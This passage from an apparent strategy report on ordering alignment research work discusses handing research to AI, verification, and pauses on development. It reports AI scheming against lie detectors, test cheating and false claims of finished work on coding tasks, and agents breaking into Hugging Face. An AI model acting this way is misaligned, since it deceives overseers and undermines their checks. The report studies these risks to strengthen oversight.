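| R starts immediately, B at month 6 | 7.2 | Month 18 |
| R starts immediately, both teams build B once R succeeds | 4.8 | Month 24 |

Starting B at month 6 instead of immediately saves three months of work on average without delaying the agenda. The second team can spend those six months on the fallback. The plan has no slack, though, so if the programming takes a month longer than planned, the agenda will be a month late.

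This argument supports starting with the longest chain, which may not be the hardest part. If B required a two-year wait for a developer to grant access to its models, someone would have to start on B first, even if B were sure to succeed.

Makers of drugs and pesticides face a similar choice, since one failed test wastes the money they spent on the rest. Maravelias and Grossmann worked through an example with ten tests in *A New MILP Variable Resource Constrained Scheduling Model*. With one unit of each kind of staff or equipment per test, testing took 79 months and cost about $409,000, leaving an expected loss of $59,000. Putting more resources into each test cut the time to 71 months, and buying extra equipment cut it to 64. The cost rose to about $558,000, but earlier sales turned the expected loss into a gain of $242,000.

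That product had about a 73% chance of passing every test. An agenda with a 40% chance of success wastes more of its parallel work, and *Managing technology risk in R&D project planning* counts such waste among the disadvantages it weighs against the time saved. But saving time may matter more in alignment, because a late method may be worth nothing, while a late drug loses only some of its sales.

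Teams can also try alternatives in parallel. Suppose R's first experiment has two possible methods, each with a 50% chance of working. Trying both at once takes six months and two trials, while trying them in turn takes nine months and 1.5 trials on average. Trying them in turn also lets the team use what it learned from the first trial to design the second, an advantage that *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* includes in its model. That learning may be worth the wait if the deadline is distant.

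### Can more people shorten the hardest part?

Some alignment researchers think that extra people can't speed up much of their field's work. In one toy model, the work takes 1,000 person-years in total. People can do 900 of these in separate five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four projects that take 25 years each, however many people join. If AGI is 26 years away, the five-year pieces can wait for 21 years, as long as 180 people are available then, but the four long projects have to start within a year.

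Researchers who take this view expect theory to be the slowest part. Many people can study the behaviour of today's models at the same time, but a new way of thinking about minds may need one person to work on it for years. Some fields advanced only when a new generation, trained on the old concepts, noticed what was wrong with them. Recruiting more people with their own ideas doesn't necessarily speed this up, because if every idea takes 30 years to produce results, pursuing a hundred at once still takes 30 years.

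Critics reply that if ideas differ greatly in quality, trying more of them raises the chance of finding a very good one. They also argue that engineering work can be split among many people, as rapid technical progress in wartime suggests. Alignment may not need a complete theory either. Researchers might get by with practical methods that are good enough for the next generation of AI, which could then help with the one after that. The numbers in the toy model are also invented, so it shows why dependent steps matter but not how many there are.

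A long lead time is a reason to start early only if someone can finish before the deadline. If the deadline is 12 months away, two teams cannot complete a chain of sequential steps that takes 18 months, however they divide the work, and a 25-year project would not finish in time under any of the shorter forecasts.

### Could AI finish what people start?

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) argues that people should start research they cannot finish before the deadline, because AI may take it over. The AI systems that later do the research, or their supervisors, will choose from the directions that people have already made intelligible. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda could be used as a prompt to direct AI towards a particular problem. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

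Nesov adds that AI can advance a line of research better if people already understand it well. He therefore thinks it can be important to make as much partial progress as possible in the years or months that remain, especially on subjects such as decision theory and the theory of agents, which have little prospect of near-term use. His argument doesn't require any chance that timelines are long. (David Manheim, who agreed with him, thought they might be. He pointed out that superintelligence could still be far off even if something close to AGI arrives soon.)

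Partial progress can save time or improve the direction of the work. To see when it saves enough time to matter, suppose one team faces the 18-month version of R and the 12-month version of B. The deadline is at month 12. AI researchers will become available at month 9, and they can get through R's chain of experiments four times as fast as people and build B 20 times as fast.

If the team spends its nine months on R, the AI needs another 2.25 months to complete it, just in time for the deadline. If the team spends them on B, the AI has to do all of R, which takes 4.5 months and misses the deadline. B is never the obstacle, because the AI could build all of it in less than three weeks.

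The head start determines whether R is finished in time only if the AI works on R three to six times as fast as people do. A slower AI can't finish the remaining nine months of work in time, and a faster one can do all of R in three months without the head start.

There are good reasons to expect R to speed up less than B. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, observes that some of the computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More computing power lets researchers run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. Extra AI researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, which is difficult when they are copies of the same model with the same biases. On the pessimistic assumption that output grows with the number of researchers raised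 to the power 0.4, having 50 times as many researchers gets the work done only about five times as fast.

Trammell also expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies need no training and can share code and experiment logs. He says hardly anyone has studied how far research can be divided. A team therefore can't know whether its speed-up will be between three and six, and shouldn't rest the case for R on time saved alone.

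### Is the head start worth what it costs?

Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter on Nesov's post, accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing but asked how much better. If powerful AI is months or a few years away, working on theory takes time from interpretability, government policy or monitoring existing models. He guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful.

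In the example, R has a 40% chance of being possible, and the alternative might be worth 0.1, the value given earlier to B on its own. Starting R is better only if the head start raises the AI's chance of finishing R, assuming R is possible, by more than 25 percentage points, since 0.4 × 0.25 is 0.1. A team's work could raise it that much if it lets the AI meet a deadline it would otherwise miss, but a vague research direction is unlikely to do so.

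Charbel-Raphaël also worried that if current theories of agency are badly mistaken, AIs that start their research from them might entrench the mistake. He suggested giving AIs less but better guidance, perhaps about methods or verification. He also suspected motivated reasoning, because Nesov's argument suits people who already do this kind of research. That is a good reason to examine the argument closely, though it doesn't count against any particular step.

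Other commenters questioned whether people could trust the AI. Kajus called this the big "if" in the argument. Haiku wrote that the AI people want as a research assistant is itself misaligned. This objection is especially serious for R, because a team that gives R to a capable model has to rely on the model before the team can check whether it is honest. A scheming model would have a strong reason to deliver a lie detector that misses its own lies.

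The team can avoid this circle only if it can check the result without trusting whoever produced it. The commenter Mis-Understandings came close to this conclusion. They wrote that if AI assistance will arrive soon, the most important things to produce now are a way to verify an approach, so that people can hand it off, and information about whether the approach is workable at all. They thought this would favour long-term projects in which people can do the hard part first. By the same reasoning, people should be slower to delegate work that is hard to explain or judge, because they have less reason to assume good faith in an AI than in a human colleague.

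### What do AI's mathematical results show?

Mathematics offers the best evidence that AI can complete hard work that people have left unfinished. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to improve even slightly on the approximation that a standard technique gives. In a post called *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the theorist Scott Aaronson counted the proof among 372 major results that OpenAI published on the same day.

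Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP the following month. Leslie Valiant posed this problem in the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, whose formulas differ only in plus and minus signs. The determinant is quick to compute, but Valiant conjectured that the permanent needs a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that Anthropic's proof gives a somewhat stronger lower bound than OpenAI's. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Tom Gur of Cambridge thought the advance went far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques.

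The closest case to the handoff Nesov describes is a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. They couldn't prove it, but they proved that if it were true, a quantum computer answering yes-or-no questions would, on most inputs, have no more than a polynomial advantage in how much of the input it has to look up. An attempted proof in 2019 was wrong. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that AI supplied a correct proof in November 2026. The limit on quantum computers followed at once because Aaronson and Ambainis had already proved that it would.

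This supports Nesov's claim that incomplete work can direct later research. But it doesn't support starting with the hardest part, because Aaronson and Ambainis had finished the easier part and left the hardest part open. They contributed most to the eventual result by stating that open part exactly and proving that it mattered.

It is less clear whether partial progress on the hardest part itself would have helped. Dana Moshkovitz, who spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, described OpenAI's proof in messages that Aaronson posted on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*. She said the proof relies on a bizarre new code, unlike the ones researchers in the area had been using. The paper also cites a lot of earlier work, though she found the citations often irrelevant and the paper unreadable without AI help. So human progress may have contributed something, but the AI didn't simply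 continue the approach people had been taking.

A head start can also lose its value quickly. Dor Minzer of MIT had worked on related problems for seven years when he heard that OpenAI might have a proof. According to 返朴's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), he and two doctoral students rushed out a 95-page paper on a weaker conjecture three days later, and OpenAI published the stronger result within about three weeks. Minzer's theorem is still correct, but OpenAI did not need it to prove the stronger result.

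These successes are a selected sample. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 each but didn't say how many unsuccessful attempts it had paid for. OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged trying other major problems without success, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. He said OpenAI had solved no Millennium Prize problem yet. By late November, however, Anthropic had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which settles one. An AI's failure at R this year may reveal little about what its successor can do a few months later.

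People could rely on many of these proofs before anyone understood them, because the companies also released versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mistakes also tend to surface early when work can be checked. 返朴 reports that, the day after its October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and corrected 14 others because of a sign error.

Lean verifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people meant, as 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) points out. People still have to check that themselves. This is a small job for VP ≠ VNP, because mathematicians agree on the definitions, but it would be most of the difficulty for R, because there is no agreed definition of a model's beliefs.

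### Who would get to use the AI?

Nesov's plan also needs someone to run the research. Nikola Jurkovic argued that the AI workforce at an AI company is unlikely to pursue a research direction that the company's leaders don't respect, so researchers with long-term ideas should build credibility and a convincing case. He added that companies may want human experts to supervise large numbers of AI agents, and may prefer people with recognised credentials.

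John Wentworth disagreed about who would decide. He thought no company had a lasting lead, so as long as one company kept selling access to its best models, outsiders could use them for whatever they liked. Lucas Teixeira replied that companies control the computing power and would devote more of it to their own research once AI could automate that research. Wentworth doubted that computing power would limit alignment research at all.

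Thane Ruthenis suggested that companies might stop selling their strongest models, for instance because those models were too useful for cyberattacks. If progress also accelerated, a 90-day delay could put outsiders a generation behind.

The results of 2026 give some support to both sides. Each solved problem cost less than $2,000, so a small charity could pay for several attempts, which fits Wentworth's view. But OpenAI used a model that it had not yet released, and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP with an internal research version of Claude. An outside team would have had to wait for comparable models. In the earlier example, the AI has only three months to finish R, so a 90-day wait would use up nearly all of that time. A team outside the companies should arrange access in advance, or make its problem so clear and obviously useful that someone inside will work on it.

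### How can automated research go wrong unnoticed?

AI also does a growing share of research that proof checkers can't verify. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision. That estimate covers AI research in general and measures who led the work, so it doesn't show whether AI would do alignment research reliably.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, give reasons to expect trouble even if the AI isn't scheming. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people judge whether the next is safe. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the new agents.

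Some of the work in such a plan is "crisp", meaning that experts can reliably agree on whether it is correct, as with proofs or code for an experiment. Other work is "fuzzy", with no clear standard of success. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The danger comes from fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, because an AI that learns from human approval will learn to repeat the errors people approve of.

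Bowkis and colleagues think alignment has many tasks like this. Nobody can safely put a dangerous model in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does. Researchers instead study substitutes, such as honesty tests, weaker models with a planted flaw, or readings of a model's activations. They then have to judge what the results imply about the model they care about. A computer can check the code and the statistics, but not this judgment.

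Human researchers make such errors as well. Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors of AI researchers to be harder to find, for several reasons:

- Training selects for work that reviewers accept, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss.
- AI makes mistakes that people don't expect. It might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test, for example, and thereby reveal the test's purpose to the model that takes it.
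- AI produces so much research that reviewers have to hurry.
- Some of its arguments may eventually be too complex or unfamiliar for people to follow.

A safety assessment can also fail even when every paper behind it is accurate. Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming. Ten papers test the model, and each is certain to be reassuring if it isn't scheming and has a 50% chance of being reassuring if it is. If the papers are independent and all ten are reassuring, the chance of scheming falls to 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rest on the same assumption about how models behave. The assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and if it is false, every paper will be reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. Ten reassuring papers then lower the chance of scheming only to about 9%. Papers by copies of the same model are likely to share such assumptions, and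 reviewers may not notice which ones.

In other sciences, researchers usually correct mistakes like these after later experiments or practical failures expose them. Alignment researchers may not be able to, because a wrong assessment can lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone discovers the mistake.

Researchers have two main ideas for training AI to do this work well, and Bowkis and colleagues find gaps in both. A developer could train the AI on similar tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over, but can't confirm that it has without a way to judge the harder tasks. The developer could instead break a hard judgement into easier ones, as in debate, but some of those will still be fuzzy, and existing methods have no good way to combine evidence that shares hidden assumptions.

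Their argument is mainly conceptual, and they don't measure how often AI researchers make undetected errors in alignment work. But some of the evidence they cite is directly relevant to a hard part that may be impossible. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time.

This matters most for the hardest part, because the more likely a part is to be impossible, the less a team should trust an apparent solution it can't check. Suppose AI researchers always solve R if it is possible, and return a convincing but false solution 30% of the time if it isn't. If R has a 60% chance of being impossible, about 31% of the solutions the team receives would be false. If that chance were only 10%, about 3% would be false.

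A check that caught nine out of ten false solutions would cut the 31% to about 4%. This gives some support to Mis-Understandings's advice to work on verification first. Information about feasibility also helps, because the team can use it to judge how suspicious to be.

### Which work should people do first?

A hard part is suitable to hand off to AI if people can say in advance exactly what would count as success, and if checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Open conjectures meet both conditions, as does the Alignment Research Center's goal of estimating a network's behaviour better than simple counting does. A project to work out what it would mean for a model to be honest meets neither, so an AI could write a persuasive answer that no one knows how to test.

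Most hard parts, including R, contain both kinds of work. AI could search for a readout that detects planted secrets, including in models that researchers have trained to hide them. People could hold back some of those models to score each attempt. But someone also has to judge whether planted secrets are enough like real deception for a good score to mean anything, which is difficult given the shortage of reliable examples that Smith and colleagues described.

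A team that expects to hand R over should therefore work on the test for R before spending much time on methods. In the earlier example, nine months of work on methods mattered only if AI was three to six times as fast as people. A good test would be useful however fast AI was, because even an AI that could solve R in a day would need a way to show people that it had. Google DeepMind's advice to wait for better models applies less to this work, since the team needs the test by the time the models arrive.

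The test also needs to be checked. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one group has an AI hide errors in a set of research papers and another group tries to find them with AI assistance. The errors the second group misses would show the team where its reviewers are weak. They also suggest giving AI agents the notes and code from finished research projects the agents haven't seen, to see how well the agents would have continued the work.

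Short experiments that could rule out an approach come next. The team should record why each attempt failed so that AI researchers don't spend their first weeks repeating it. But those researchers should treat the record only as evidence. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture used a construction that specialists hadn't considered, and a confident note that only certain methods deserve attention might have discouraged it.

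Routine engineering can often wait. Jurkovic recommended postponing projects that need a lot of it until AI makes engineering easy compared with other work. Coding is one of the crisp tasks, and Claude's proof of VP ≠ VNP came with 73,000 lines of Lean. If people built B now, they might spend months on software that an AI could soon write in days.

The team still needs the small piece of B that lets it record activations, and developers may need a basic monitor before AI can build a better one. Jurkovic also noted that working software can help persuade a company to take a research direction seriously. The plan assumes that capable AI engineers will arrive early enough to build B and connect it to a developer's systems before the deadline. If they might not, the team should build at least the basic monitor itself.

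The team has less reason to postpone the engineering once AI can do most of it. In the original example, building B before R wasted an average of 3.6 months. If AI tools cut B from six months to two weeks, the average waste falls to 0.3 months, and the team can have the software running while its people work on the test for R.

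## What use is a finding of infeasibility when no other agenda can be finished?

Developers decide when to train and release their models, and governments can restrict them, so the deadline that the calculations so far hold fixed is partly a choice. If a team learns that R is impossible when it has no time left for another agenda, it can still tell developers and governments. The finding is useful if they slow down in response.

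In the gain formula, the fallback then becomes "persuade decision-makers to delay", which changes the minimum useful time. In the earlier example with a 14-month deadline, starting with R gained nothing because the research fallback needed 12 months and the team had only eight left when R failed. Suppose the team can make its case to developers in four months, and there is a 25% chance that they agree to wait a year. If they agree, the deadline moves to month 26. The team, then at month 10, has 16 months left, which is enough for the research fallback worth 0.3.

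The gain from starting with R is now 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.045, because a team that starts with B learns of R's failure only at month 12, too late to make its case. If making the case took nine months instead of four, neither team could do it in time, and the gain would be zero again.

The 0.3 covers only this team's fallback, but a delay gives every other alignment team the same extra year. However, the finding deserves credit only for the difference it makes. If developers would be just as likely to wait without it, the team should start persuading them on the first day.

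### How MIRI turned from research to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment since about 2003, has made this switch. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, its research staff had come to think it moderately more likely that AGI would arrive by 2035. One reason was AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players without any major new concept. Shorter timelines changed which research the staff expected to produce useful results in time, and they began exploring new directions in private.

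MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) describes the new work, which went straight to what this report calls the hardest part of alignment. Developers usually build AI by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers little by little until it performs well, so nobody designs what happens inside. MIRI thought that AGI built on similar principles would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made it much more robust. It therefore looked for a different foundation that would be as widely applicable but would produce systems people could understand and direct.

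MIRI's staff wrote that haste was essential, and they recruited engineers to build software for testing their ideas. They also admitted that their evidence of progress was mostly abstract argument, with little concrete demonstration. Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, wrote that none of them expected the research to die soon.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it their main focus. He didn't know whether the staff had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others moved to new experiments. A MIRI employee, looking back on an ambitious research push that he dated to 2020 and 2021, called it the right bet, though it had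 produced essentially nothing.

MIRI had no fallback ready and spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, supporting its older research on a smaller scale and writing up its views. It didn't turn to policy and communications until 2023, according to its 2024 strategy update. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understand such systems much better. If governments wouldn't agree to that, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project later.

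By then, MIRI's staff had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. After the release of ChatGPT, policymakers and the public had also begun to take the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked this risk with pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but it thought every other plan was even less likely to.

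About three years passed between the failure and the new strategy. MIRI spent part of that time on research it might have skipped, but a campaign in December 2020 would probably have reached a much smaller audience. The minimum time a team needs for useful persuasion therefore depends on events outside its control, which is less true of a research fallback. The team may also lack the right people. A commenter on MIRI's announcement supported the change but noted that MIRI had probably hired its staff for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment, while policy work may need quite different skills.

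### Was this a finding about feasibility or about time?

Soares's reason for stopping was mainly that progress was too slow for a field with a deadline. With a later deadline, the same progress might have justified carrying on. He still had some hope in the theory, and he left open the possibility that MIRI had done the work badly, in which case another team might succeed with the same theory.

The deadline MIRI had in mind wasn't especially close by current standards. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one researcher forecast 52. If each attempt at R took six months, a team could make many attempts in nine years. MIRI's conclusion therefore depended at least as much on how long it expected the research to take as on when it expected AGI.

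By 2024, Soares and Yudkowsky held the stronger view that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should first find ways to make people smarter. That is closer to a judgement of infeasibility, though it is about the researchers' ability rather than the problem itself.

Whether R is slow or impossible matters to anyone whom MIRI asks for a delay. If R is possible but slow, a delay provides the time it needs. If R is impossible, another year won't help, and decision-makers have to find a plan that doesn't need R or give up building the AI that does. A finding that R only needs more time supports a pause with a foreseeable end, which is easier to ask for than a permanent one.

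MIRI published Lisa Thiergart's dissent from the change alongside the announcement. She accepted that a policy push could help in the short term, but she thought research was MIRI's greater advantage over the longer term and wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers. She expected more from technical arguments aimed at regulators, government advisers and decision-makers at AI companies than from philosophical arguments aimed at the public. If she is right, a team that stops doing research to campaign for a delay may lose the technical arguments that would have made its campaign convincing.

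A commenter on the announcement objected that MIRI had given up too early. The commenter estimated that only about 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared basic assumptions. A problem can look hopeless for years simply because everyone has the wrong concepts. Physicists in the late 19th century, for example, spent decades looking for the ether, the medium in which they thought light travelled, because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. Progress came quickly after Einstein dropped that idea.

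This is a good reason not to read MIRI's failure as proof that alignment is impossible. It is a weaker reason to keep working on the same agenda, because a team can't count on a sudden breakthrough before its deadline. The objection supports the commenter's proposal that more people try approaches that don't share MIRI's assumptions. One defender of MIRI's choice was comfortable assuming that nobody would solve alignment in time, but would have been much less keen on government intervention without that assumption.

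### How long would a delay have to be?

The use of an infeasibility finding depends on how quickly safety research makes AI safer, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds an economic model around this unknown. In it, a developer divides its computing power among serving customers, capabilities research, and safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces the danger from every later AI system.

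The danger is an irreversible loss of control, and it has two sources. Operating a model carries some risk every month, and moving to a more capable model carries a risk that doesn't depend on how slowly the developer gets there. The monthly hazard is

[h(F) + k(F) × (speed of progress)] × e^(−S),

where F is the capability of the best model, h is the hazard of operating it, k is the hazard of each step up in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each time S grows by about 0.69, the hazard halves.

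A regulator wants to promise a ceiling on the monthly hazard. It also wants to promise that no level of capability will arrive more than a set number of months late, so that a rival doesn't take the lead. To stay under the ceiling, the developer needs a minimum of safety knowledge by the time the final model arrives. A short delay is enough to build up that knowledge if safety research is productive, but if it is unproductive, the developer needs longer than the second promise allows. The regulator therefore can't guarantee both unless it can rule out very low productivity.

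Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's organisation. The scenario begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI is better than top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The leading country can delay by about 12 months before a rival catches up, which limits the total to 30 months.

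Without any safety knowledge, the hazard of operating the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. Gan fitted the productivity of safety research to the AI Futures Project's estimate of how far regulation could reduce the risk. At that productivity, a developer that put all its computing power into safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or 17.2 months in total, which fits within 30 months. But if the true productivity is less than 0.57 (17.2/30) of the fitted value, no plan can keep both promises.

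A real plan also has to leave computing power for building the final model. In the plan Gan studies most closely, the developer spends the first year only on safety research, then does the 18 months of development it put off. Its computing power quadruples during that first year, so the same development research takes an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The plan fulfills both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At exactly 0.69, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

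This leaves customers without service for 30 months and deprives them of 13% of the value they would have received over five years. For productivity between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan doesn't know whether any plan would work.

### When is it best to learn first?

Gan also compares different times for a single 12-month pause, in which the developer moves its capability research budget to safety. The choice here is when to do safety research rather than which part of an agenda to work on, but the considerations are similar. An early pause protects more of what follows, but a later one may be more productive because better models help with the research and the results have less time to go out of date.

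| Productivity of safety research at the end, compared with the start | Share of early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts immediately | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

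Waiting helps noticeably only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge also loses much of its value. Even then, it lowers the risk by only about three percentage points.

With a ceiling on the hazard, the pause may have to start later than that. In the last case in the table, where the ceiling is about three times as high as the scenario's, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 keep the hazard under the ceiling. Earlier pauses don't produce enough lasting knowledge to protect the final models, and later ones start after the hazard has passed the ceiling. With the scenario's own ceiling, no 12-month pause of this kind is enough.

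The case closest to a finding of infeasibility is one in which safety research achieves nothing. Slowing down can then make things worse, because the developer spends longer operating dangerous models. One set of limits on how the developer divides its computing power extends the 18 months to 30 and raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points. A year's pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because the first model isn't very dangerous and the developer has more computing power afterwards, which gets it through the later stages faster. A year's pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk.

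These results assume that the danger ends once the developer reaches the final model, for instance because that model helps align its successors. This is hard to believe if safety research achieves nothing, so the results are a poor argument for going faster. But they suggest that a team with strong evidence against R should ask developers to stop before building dangerous models, rather than to slow down.

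Gan's numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements, and other forecasters put the risk much lower. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put it at 5–10%. The productivity thresholds stay the same if the risk is lower, provided the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion.

The model also has no separate subproblems. In it, every month of research adds some protection, which isn't true of an agenda that works only if every subproblem is solved. If a year's pause ended with B complete and R unsolved, developers would have only B's stand-alone value.

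But the regulator most needs to know something much like what the team wants to learn about R. Evidence that productivity is below 0.57 shows that the regulator must give up one of the promises, and it is better to learn this before making them. If the regulator could instead rule out anything below the fitted productivity, the smallest loss to customers under this type of plan would be 4.1% of five years' service instead of 13%. So when regulators can move the deadline, research on how well safety methods work is valuable even if it doesn't improve them.

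### Designing a project that can stop

A finding of infeasibility changes the pace of AI development only if someone has the authority and the will to act on it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how the US government could ensure this if it took over AGI development, but takes no position on whether it should. Her first priority for such a project is to keep assessing how hard alignment is, so that the project can halt before a catastrophe if it isn't on track. Her second is to keep the option of abandoning the race.

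The project would track indicators such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). If methods for reducing these problems kept working as models grew, that would suggest alignment is relatively easy, while persistent problems would suggest it is hard. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage, so that the people who want to continue don't also decide how dangerous continuing is.

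Tests of this kind will often be inconclusive, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a project might then accept some risk of catastrophe because it fears an adversary will overtake it. She proposes shifting the burden of proof. Before training a model, using it internally or giving it new permissions, technical staff would have to present evidence that the step is safe, and a board of experts would have to approve it by a supermajority. If the evidence were unclear, the project would stop.

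Under this rule, a team only has to point out that nobody has shown R to work. That is much easier than showing that R is impossible, since a failed attempt is only weak evidence of impossibility. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that such a rule is likely to make pauses necessary, because she doubts that developers can produce watertight safety cases for very advanced models before they are able to train them.

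### What happened with GPT-6.1 Astra

No government has set up such a project, but OpenAI has introduced alignment evaluations that can block a model even from internal use, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

OpenAI had already slowed down once in the summer of 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it paused some training for two weeks to improve security and monitoring. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted one on August 28, as its *Path to Astra* explains. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing work on a model specifically because of cyber risks. OpenAI said throughout that it would eventually release Astra.

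OpenAI cancelled the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its evaluation results. It had been due in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

Bad results can therefore delay a model quickly when the developer runs the tests itself and has already decided what would count as failure. It may also have helped that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly supported a slower pace earlier that month, as had Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other industry leaders (The Irish Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

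The example is limited, however, because OpenAI found that one model behaved worse than its predecessor, not that a way of aligning models could never work. A finding that R is impossible would call for a much longer delay and would apply to every developer that relied on R.

### Will decision-makers believe the result?

An alignment team and a government minister can draw different conclusions from the same failure. The team started with a 60% chance that R is impossible. If the minister starts with 20%, a failed six-month attempt raises that estimate only to 33%, because the attempt would fail half the time even if R were possible. A failure in the two-week classifier test from earlier would raise the minister's estimate from 20% to 75%, because that test rarely fails if R is possible.

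A team that may have to persuade outsiders should therefore prefer tests whose results outsiders can check and would find surprising. MIRI was in a much weaker position because it had kept the research private, its evidence of progress had been abstract, and it couldn't say why the project had failed. This evidence was enough for MIRI to change its own plans, but it would give a sceptical government little reason to change its policy. In its later communications, MIRI relied instead on broader arguments about how little anyone understands about aligning AI.

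A team that reports infeasibility also risks its reputation. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update worried that if MIRI based its whole case on alignment being hard, and the field then made progress or seemed to most people to have made it, MIRI could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. The defender of MIRI's choice replied that MIRI had other arguments too, and wanted to keep making this one because it was true. A team can reduce the risk by reporting exactly what failed instead of announcing that alignment is impossible.

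Even if people believe the result, it may not delay the deadline long enough, because rivals can keep working. In the example at the start of this section, developers agreed to wait a year and the deadline moved from month 14 to month 26. If a rival six months behind kept going, the deadline would move only to month 20. The team would then have 10 months left after making its case, two fewer than its fallback needs. Gan's model allows for rivals only by limiting the delay to a year, and doesn't consider how they might react.

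Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a separate project to develop ways of checking whether countries are keeping to an agreement to restrict AI, so that stopping doesn't have to mean falling behind. Possible methods include on-site inspections, remote sensing and controls built into AI chips. This work has to start well before R is found to have failed, because a team that learns of the failure eight months before the deadline can use an existing verification system to argue for a joint pause, but probably can't wait for one to be invented.

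The prospect of a delay strengthens the case for testing R early, because a finding that R can't work can then be useful even when no time is left for other research. But the bad news that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra came from evaluations of a finished model, not from an attempt to solve the hardest part of an agenda. In the example, B is the part that could produce such news. If auditors used B to catch a leading model lying to its developer, that might do more to win a delay than a careful argument that R can't work. This would add to B's stand-alone value and, with a short deadline, could be a reason to build at least the basic monitor first.

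## How do funding and morale affect which part is done first?

A team may start with B even if it knows that it should start with R. The calculations so far assumed that the team chooses whatever is best for its goal. But researchers also need salaries, renewed grants and some sense of progress, and B provides these more reliably than R.

In *Tackle the Monkey First* (2016), Teller imagines a team that has to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. He thinks the team should spend no time on the pedestal. But he expects some people to build it first, because the boss will eventually ask for a status update, and a handsome pedestal makes a better impression than a long list of reasons why it is hard to teach a monkey to talk.

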